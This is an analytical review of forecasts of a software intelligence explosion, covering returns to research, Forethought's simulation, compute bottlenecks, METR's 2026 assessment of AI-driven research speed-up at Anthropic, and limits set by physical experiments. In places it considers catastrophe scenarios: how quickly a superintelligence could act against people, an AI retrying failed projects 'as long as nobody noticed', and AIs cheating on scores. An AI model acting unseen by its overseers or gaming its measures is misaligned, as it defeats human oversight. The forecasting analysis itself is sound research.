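The quantity q is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. It is useful because history offers some evidence about it. Eth and Davidson take most of their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that compared growth in the number of researchers in a field with improvement in that field's algorithms.

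| Field | Central estimate of q |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision, where plausible values of q run from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise the range to about 1 to 4 because the data leave out improvements made after a model's main training and entirely new capabilities, each of which might double q. But past researchers also had more chips to experiment with every year. With the number of chips fixed, Eth and Davidson cut the range to roughly 0.5 to 2, which includes both a fizzle and an explosion. They consider an explosion at least decently likely but say nobody can be confident either way.

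Software progress could be alarming even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Suppose the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. If q is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If q is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

More recent estimates are slightly higher but no more certain. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, found central values of q between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but for two of the areas the 90 per cent interval extends below 1. They warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions that are "shakier than most people realize".

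Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate if nothing else slowed it down. Software currently doubles about every 4.5 months. Each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

One reason to doubt the 17 months is the value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double their progress, which is the opposite of what duplicated work would do, and Ord's version of the equation does not allow λ above 1. Forethought's later model sets it at 0.6. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly, and with λ at 0.6 and the same q, a tenfold acceleration takes about three years.

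The other is the generation time. By the end of the 17 months, software would be doubling every two weeks. If it still took three months to train a new model, each model would have to be about a hundred times better than the last to keep up. Developers could partly avoid this in two ways, though nobody knows how much either would help. They could improve an existing model without retraining it, or they could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer with a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model.

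### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025) uses four inputs to estimate how large such an explosion would be. Its scenario starts on the day a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold while compute stays constant.

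| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| q, the returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the benefit of adding researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Forethought's q also accounts for how extra researchers help less without extra compute for experiments.

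The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/q − 1)) times as long as the one before. They also lower q slightly with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops. They repeat the calculation many times, picking the inputs at random from the ranges in the table.

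They report the results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. They attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

| Amount of progress | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

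Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to about 60 and 20 per cent. It took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, to ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. They think a further three years' worth of progress, starting from AIs that already match top experts at AI research, would produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many broad areas. They do not expect 30 years of progress in one year unless an entirely new approach to AI emerges. They describe their forecasts as more conservative than those of Bostrom, who found a transition within days or weeks plausible.

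They also tried assuming that developers must retrain each model from scratch, which hardly changed the results. In a separate variation, letting automation build up gradually from today's AI raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32 per cent, probably because that version starts with a higher q and a more distant ceiling.

The one-year results depend little on the feedback loop. With the median inputs, each doubling at first takes 97 per cent as long as the one before, so progress initially accelerates only slowly. If progress instead stayed at its initial speed all year, fitting in three years' worth would need an immediate speed-up of at least six times, and ten years' worth would need at least 20 times. Forethought assumes that the initial speed-up is between 2 and 32 times, with each doubling in that range equally likely. The chance of reaching six times is then 60 per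 cent, and the chance of reaching 20 times is 17 per cent. Both are nearly the same as the simulation's results.

The feedback loop matters over four months. In the simulation, the chance of fitting three years of progress into that time is 41 per cent. At a constant speed, it would be 21 per cent, and fitting in ten years would be impossible. So the feedback mainly affects the chance of a short burst of very fast progress, which is the case that matters most for a fast take-off.

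The headline figures are therefore only as reliable as the estimate of the immediate speed-up, and the evidence for that estimate is thin. A survey of five AI researchers gave estimates for overall progress ranging from 2 to 20 times. Other methods gave speed-ups in software progress of between 5 and 28 times, and one gave 417 times for a more capable AI. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a cautious range.

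Estimates of how far AI could improve before reaching a limit are even closer to guesswork. Davidson and Houlden list ways in which an AI might learn more efficiently than a human brain and estimate a range for each gain, such as 3 to 300 times for better-quality data. Multiplying the ranges together gives a total gain of 10^4 to 10^14 times. They cut the upper figure to 10^10 because 10^14 seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap. No measurement shows that better data could give even a 3-fold gain, or rules out a 3,000-fold one.

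Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they do not put much faith in the specific numbers. Running a simulation many times cannot make its inputs more accurate, and a reader who skips the caveats can easily mistake the percentages for measurements. The model is still useful for finding out which guesses matter. For example, someone who expects an immediate speed-up of only three times can see that making three years of progress in one year would need substantial help from the feedback loop.

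### Where an explosion would stop

Writers sometimes assume that an intelligence explosion would end in something close to omniscience. Ord lists several ceilings it might hit, most of them lower than that:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, could lose a game with the odds against it, and might find some predictions impossible to compute.
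- **Resources.** The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may not be the best possible mind for the same computing power.
- **Training data.** Some skills depend on information that nobody has written down.
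- **The starting point.** The first AI in the chain may have flaws that stop the climb before any of the other limits matter.

Two intelligence explosions could therefore stop at very different levels of ability. If one stalled just above the best human experts, humanity would face a far weaker opponent than most catastrophe scenarios describe.

### How the choice of measure affects the answer

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so A could stand for many things. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether progress is faster than exponential can likewise depend on which scale a researcher picks.

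Changing the scale on which a quantity is measured does not usually remove a singularity. If the quantity goes to infinity by some date, for example, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that some changes of scale do remove it. Suppose an AI's success rate on some kind of task rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent and eventually to 100. Its average time between failures grows tenfold and then becomes infinite, which looks like an explosion, although the AI has merely stopped making mistakes and its success rate has risen by one percentage point.

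The same applies to METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Ord argues that if that length became infinite, the AI would be perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be uncreative or slow to learn from new examples.

The standard equation has a related weakness when A stands for efficiency. It then describes a rapidly growing number of AI researchers, who need not be any cleverer than the first. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But greater efficiency may not help much with tasks that nobody has a clear way to score, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. A developer could end up with a practically unlimited supply of AI researchers that were superb at mathematics and programming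 but worse than people at, say, judging how a rival government would react to a threat.

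## Limits of computing power and data, and the speed-up measured in 2026

A company with millions of AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips. Machine learning researchers usually can't tell from theory whether a new training method will work, so they have to test it by training a model, which uses compute. If progress depends mostly on these tests, extra researchers would end up waiting for chips, however clever they were.

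Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out this objection before arguing against it. AIs could waste less compute by, for example, planning tests better and stopping hopeless ones early. Sceptics reply that waste can fall only so far. After that, each new idea takes more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down.

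### A formula for the bottleneck

A bakery with one oven gains from hiring a second baker and perhaps a third, but not from a hundredth. Economists describe such cases with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. α (alpha) is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, a shortage of either input limits how much more of the other can raise Y.

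If compute stays at 1, both inputs have equal weight and ρ = −0.5, the labour term is 1/√L, which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Output then approaches 0.5^(1/−0.5) = 0.5^(−2) = 4, so even an infinite number of AI researchers would make software progress only four times as fast. With ρ = −0.2, the cap is 0.5^(−5), or 32. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Y = √(KL), an equal-weight Cobb–Douglas function, and there is no cap.

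| Research labour | Speed-up if ρ = −0.5 | Speed-up if ρ = −0.2 | Speed-up if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | No cap |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which Davidson calculates would imply caps between 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate for American manufacturing of roughly −0.4, which implies a cap of about 6. They concluded that, with that value, a software explosion would end before AI became ten times more efficient.

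The weights matter too, though Davidson treats them as less important. If compute has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the cap at ρ = −0.5 rises from 4 to 11. Nobody has good evidence for either number in AI research, so any single cap is a rough guess.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used AI companies' behaviour to try to estimate how easily compute can replace researchers. They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by shifting heavily towards compute, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should barely change its mix.

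The size of the response is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). There is a cap if the elasticity is below 1 but not if it is above 1. In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model it was about 2.6, so compute would not hold back an explosion. Their second model measures compute by how many experiments it could run on models close in size to the best current ones. Those models have grown enormously, so the same chips can run far fewer of these experiments. Here the elasticity was roughly zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

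Four companies over eleven years make a small sample, and the two results are too far apart to average. But they narrow the question to whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments that use little computing power, or have to test ideas at nearly full size.

### Davidson's case for a high cap

Davidson thinks small experiments will often be enough. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of ability, so more experiments become possible during the explosion even though the supply of chips does not grow. He also doubts that progress depends on near-full-size tests. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of compute, so the number of such tests the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against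 the most extreme bottleneck but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because the number of researchers grew over the same decade and could have made up for some of the loss.

He also doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. Economists usually see the ratio of labour to capital change by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Their data cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its typical one.

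Davidson also argues that labour and capital seem to substitute for each other more easily over long periods, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. A factory might take decades to reorganise this way, but he suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They would also need only one good route to better AI, such as smarter use of small tests or better software tools around an existing model, and could choose the one that needed the least compute.

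Davidson relies heavily on the argument that the usual estimates of ρ imply implausibly low caps on how much software progress can speed up. He finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed it up even tenfold. This is an intuition, though he has talked to AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help. He accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low cap.

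Davidson thinks that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that limited compute would then not slow progress much until late in an intelligence explosion. The table suggests that the slowdown would come somewhat sooner, since with a thousand times the labour, ρ = −0.2 already gives only a third of the speed that ρ = 0 gives. He very tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could deliver, within a year, the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute.

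### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Some of the most important inventions in AI look unimpressive in small tests. James Tillman and Davidson discuss two examples in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other is the mixture of experts, in which only part of a model runs on each piece of text. Both help only in large models. An automated researcher with a small experiment budget might try an equally good idea, see no benefit and discard it.

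A second problem remains even if the researcher recognises the idea. Some past software methods became more beneficial as companies trained larger models, and those benefits stop growing once the number of chips stops growing. In a later essay for Forethought, Davidson suggests that algorithmic progress might have been half as fast without the growth in training compute. That would halve q, the returns to research, which he says "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

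Halving q would lower the median in Forethought's simulation from 1.2 to 0.6. Each doubling of software would then take about 15 per cent longer than the one before, instead of 3 per cent less time. Epoch AI's central estimates, which ran from 1.2 to 1.9, would also all fall below 1. The factor of one half is a guess, but a developer could test it by measuring how much recent methods help small models.

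### Whether data would run out

AI also learns from data, and in his later essay Davidson distinguishes between shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. He worries least about quantity, because researchers can reuse the same data across experiments and better algorithms need less of it.

High-quality data is harder to produce. Companies now pay experts to record how they do difficult work, or build training exercises out of real software, and both methods rely on skill that people already have. An AI above human level would have to produce better examples than any person could give it. Davidson thinks this is possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but he expects it to take time and compute.

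Coverage could also fail if AIs matched human researchers on existing methods but fell behind them on methods the AIs had just invented. Today's models understand transformers well partly because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use them. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and current models learn poorly from a handful of papers. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". AIs could overcome it by writing the missing material themselves or by finding ways to learn from fewer examples.

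He thinks neither problem would stop an explosion, because each would slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose the first step takes two months and each later step takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. The whole series then takes ten months. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, the series takes fifteen months, and progress still accelerates. The argument fails if the slowdown grows with each step, which could happen if good training examples become harder to produce as AI moves further beyond human ability. A five-month delay also matters to anyone trying to respond, even if the pattern of acceleration stays the same.

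*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, than better designs did. Most of the gain came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers do without expertise in other fields. If AI can automate those researchers, it can probably automate that work too. However, the study used public data sets, so it provides little evidence about the expert demonstrations and training exercises that companies now buy.

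Cindy Wu objects that the hard part is turning a vague goal into a score that an AI can't cheat. Patel replies that AI research already has many good scores, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. That seems right for AI research, but much less so for skills such as negotiating or running a factory.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

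In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study based on unusual access of how much AI is speeding up research inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

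METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of how fast scores have risen since October 2025, compared with the earlier period:

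| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings nearly two years' worth of earlier progress. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including them raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.)

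METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If so, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

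Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

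The removal of the bottleneck analysis matters most here because that analysis bears directly on ρ. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a limit that is already slowing Anthropic down severely, but it doesn't rule out one that would appear at five or ten times the old pace. Outsiders also can't see what METR looked for.

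Anthropic's public account of the speed-up was more cautious than its private one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version of the report, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

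### Other explanations for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a rival explanation. Anthropic may have been late to train reasoning models on a large scale, and may now have had the same one-off boost that OpenAI had earlier. Epoch AI had already found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration was almost entirely due to OpenAI, whose pace of progress roughly doubled and then stayed steady. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled a year later.

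This fits the public scores well, and it would also help explain why the figure for all developers is lower. It does not explain METR's judgement that AI is the main cause of the acceleration today, but the evidence for that judgement is among the material Anthropic removed.

Part of the gain may also have come from a single large step. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, combined with a pace about 1.6 times the earlier one. A jump caused by one bigger model won't necessarily happen again.

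Some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI may come from compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute used for a model's final training. Allowing for this experimental compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

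Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If software progress tripled in speed because of labour alone, effective research labour must have risen more than sevenfold. If the compute for experiments also doubled, a fourfold rise in labour would be enough. This difference matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips is fixed by definition, because a speed-up that depends on buying more chips can continue only as fast as suppliers can deliver chips and power.

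### Superintelligence within a year, or a loop too weak to sustain itself

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR who did not work on the assessment, thinks that a doubling is a much bigger deal than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it in three steps:

1. Progress comes from software and from growing training compute. If only the software part has sped up, it must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty.
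2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. With equal weights and ρ = 0, the speed-up is the square root of the increase in labour, so labour must have risen 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace after several months therefore takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Cotra compares this speed-up to every researcher having ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, though people often judge their own productivity poorly.

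If better AI speeds up researchers further, and they build better AI sooner, the acceleration compounds. Cotra says the "naive extrapolation" then gives superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the pace keeps rising, but METR measured only how fast Anthropic is moving, not how fast that pace is rising. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next year brings two years' worth of progress. If it doubles again over the year, the total is 2.9 years' worth, and if it doubles every four months, 6.7. A measured pace of about two is compatible with all three. The public scores look more like a straight line that became steeper in late 2025 than a curve that keeps bending upwards, but one year of noisy data could easily hide a bend.

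The measurement is also very weak evidence about the compute cap. With the staff's figure of 12 times, the CES formula gives a speed-up in software progress of 2.4 times if ρ = −0.5, 3.0 times if ρ = −0.2 and 3.5 times if ρ = 0. METR's estimate and the staff's reports are too uncertain to distinguish between these results, but they imply very different amounts of further speed-up. Anthropic has already used up more than half of the speed-up that its present chips allow if the cap is four, but has hardly started if there is no cap.

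The futurist Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Cotra's about six weeks before METR published. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In the simplest model of such a loop, each gain in AI leads to a further gain g times as large. If g is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − g) times the first one, and the loop sustains itself only if g is at least 1. If Naam's estimate means that g is between 0.1 and 0.2, the feedback adds only 11 to 25 per cent to the progress that comes from people and chips.

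Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that progress has needed exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. He also saw no sign of acceleration. METR's findings have considerably weakened this last point, but not the others. Cotra's third step, like Naam's case, assumes that each improvement takes more work than the last. Naam and Cotra disagree about whether AI's contribution will grow faster than the difficulty does. Anthropic's results cannot show who is right, because the company's compute was growing throughout. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

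Ege Erdil, one of the three founders of Mechanize who criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds a position between the two. In November he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, on Patel's podcast. Patel (2026) summarises the debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

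Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that either is high enough for governments to need a plan. Erdil's forecast leaves about a one-in-five chance of an explosion within just over two years, even though he expects most of the economy's work to take far longer to automate.

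## Whether a superintelligence could skip experiments

An AI can test ideas about software at computer speed, but to learn how a cell or an engine behaves, it may have to wait while the cell divides or the engine wears out. This limit on progress, known as the experimental bottleneck, applies however fast the AI thinks.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the arithmetic with a shopping trip in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on their book's website. A shopper spends two hours of a three-hour trip travelling on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 1.2 hours, so the trip is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel could not get it below one hour.

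The same applies to research. Let p be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and suppose an AI thinks s times as fast. The project then goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This is the CES formula for compute bottlenecks with ρ set to −1. The table applies the law to a project that would take people ten years, with an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast.

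| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up | Time the project takes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 1 year |
| 99% | 91 times | 40 days |
| 99.9% | 500 times | 1 week |

The first and last rows lead to opposite conclusions about a fast catastrophe, and nobody has measured p for the kind of project that matters. Waiting times in past projects probably overstate the limit, because humans think slowly and so have less reason to speed up their tests.

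### Luuk's search model

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk builds the bottleneck into a simulation. An agent faces 100 ideas that might be useful, mixed in the harder settings with 900 duds that never are. How much an idea helps depends on which others the agent has already adopted, and the agent can test some ideas only after confirming others. It then repeats four steps:

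1. It lists the ideas it can test now.
2. With probability β, it picks the one that would help most. Otherwise it picks at random.
3. It spends a fixed amount of time on the test, whatever the result.
4. If the idea helps, the agent keeps it, which may open up new ideas. If not, the agent discards it.

Here β (beta) stands for intelligence and is unrelated to the β in Jones's growth model. Luuk sets it at 0.1 for a regular agent, 0.9 for a superintelligent one and 1 for a perfect chooser.

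If a share r of the available ideas would help, the chance that the next test succeeds is β + (1 − β)r. The advantage of a smarter searcher is the ratio of the two agents' chances:

M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

where β₁ belongs to the smarter agent. With β at 0.9 and 0.1, the smarter agent is 1.7 times as fast if half the ideas would help and 6.2 times as fast if 5 per cent would. As useful ideas become rarer, the advantage approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, and can never exceed it.

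Luuk ran each of six settings 100 times and measured how long the agents took to find every available improvement. A digital test takes one unit of time, and a physical test takes 100.

| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Perfect chooser | Superintelligent agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge exists, no duds | 22 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge exists, 75% duds | 98 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times |
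| Digital, 90% duds | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, 90% duds | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

Even the perfect chooser needs 902 units of time in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. It runs about nine tests in both, so nearly all of the gap arises because Luuk made physical tests 100 times as long. Nine tests would take nine months if each lasted a month, but only nine days if each lasted a day, which is fast even by Luuk's standard of a couple of weeks. The simulation therefore shows that the time needed depends on how many tests must follow one another and how long each takes, but it cannot show that physical invention is slow.

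Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast catastrophe. If most of the remaining ideas work, a regular agent finds them almost as quickly as a superintelligent one, so superintelligence adds little. If most fail, superintelligence helps a great deal, but mainly because the regular agent wastes so much time. Between the first two rows of the table, the regular agent's time more than quadruples while the superintelligent agent's barely changes. This is a good reason to doubt that a large advantage over people means fast progress. But a fast catastrophe only requires the AI to finish soon, even if people would take little longer. If the remaining steps are easy, the danger is greater, and it comes from people as well as AI.

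The size of the advantage also depends on where Luuk placed people on the intelligence scale. Nobody has measured how often a human scientist picks the best available idea, so 10 per cent is a guess. The superintelligent agent is 55 times as fast in the physical setting if the weaker agent's β is 0.009, and 82 times as fast if it is 0.0009. The perfect chooser's 902 units do not depend on this guess, so that result is more useful.

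Those 902 units depend on the fixed time per test, which Luuk calls the model's "strongest structural commitment". A superintelligence might invent quicker tests. Luuk answers that someone would first have to test the new method at the usual speed. But Luuk concedes that later tests could then become much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out.

Luuk also assumes that the perfect chooser must test an idea it already knows will work, and this assumption matters at least as much. It follows from Luuk's definitions, which count an idea as knowledge only after an experiment has confirmed it. Scientists need such confirmation to convince each other, but an AI that wants to act needs only enough confidence to take the risk.

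### Ways round a slow test

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experiments would slow a superintelligence less than the shopping trip analogy suggests, because better thinking can also reduce the need for tests, just as a good list reduces the time a shopper spends in the shop.

Sometimes the AI could replace a test with a calculation. For example, modern AIs can learn to control robots purely in simulation. That works because engineers know the mechanics of a robot well enough to write them into the program. They know much less about the inside of a living cell, so a simulated cell is less reliable, and the AI might not know where the simulation is wrong.

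The AI could also run many quick, unreliable tests in place of one slow, reliable one. If a quick test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority answer from 25 runs is right about 98 per cent of the time, provided the runs are independent. Repeating a test does not correct an error that every run shares, so if a drug works in mice but fails in people, testing it on more mice will not reveal the problem.

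A clever design can get more information from each test. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. Laboratory staff could number the samples in binary and mix drops from them into ten pools, one for each binary digit, putting a sample into a pool if it has a 1 in that place. The pools that test positive show which digits of the contaminated sample's number are 1, so ten tests run at the same time can replace 1,000. Luuk's agents cannot do this, because each of their tests settles only one idea. Luuk argues that more informative tests would cut the number needed only by a constant factor, but that is not very reassuring if a factor of three shortens the work from nine months to three.

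Luuk points out that running tests side by side does not shorten any single test. Even a thousand laboratories would need at least a year to observe the effects of a year's exposure. Laboratories also need staff, equipment and permission, so an AI would need a good deal of control before it could use them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI could build devices that do the experiments faster. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, it might order a single bacterium engineered to produce them all. Luuk's answer applies here too, since the bacterium would need testing. But the AI would do that testing only once and would save time on every later experiment.

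Finally, an AI could skip a test by building something that works whatever the result would have been. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers did this with GPS satellites, which carried one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that did not. This is practical when only one or two questions are open. With ten open questions, each with two possible answers, the design would have to work in 1,024 cases.

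Beyond that, skipping tests risks failure. Suppose a project has nine steps, like the perfect chooser's nine tests, and the AI skips the test at each step. If it is right about each step with probability 0.9, the whole project works 39 per cent of the time. At 0.99 it works 91 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 only 0.2 per cent. An AI that could try again after a failure would do better, as long as nobody noticed the failures.

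Human engineers take more care when mistakes are more serious. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast programmers, who constantly try things and fix what breaks, with the builders of space probes, who work hard to get everything right before launch and fit equipment that can run new experiments from afar. Probes show that a complex machine can work the first time it is used, but their builders spend years testing the parts in vacuum chambers and on vibrating tables. They avoid failed launches by running many smaller experiments.

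### What Einstein could work out and Archimedes could not

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to argue that an experiment can be unnecessary. In 1919, Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested the theory by photographing stars during a total eclipse, and found that the Sun bent the stars' light as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say the eight-year wait for this test did not really delay progress, because the theory already explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, and a careful thinker could have accepted it on that evidence. They add that a faster-thinking civilisation could have found quicker tests, such as comparing clocks on satellites.

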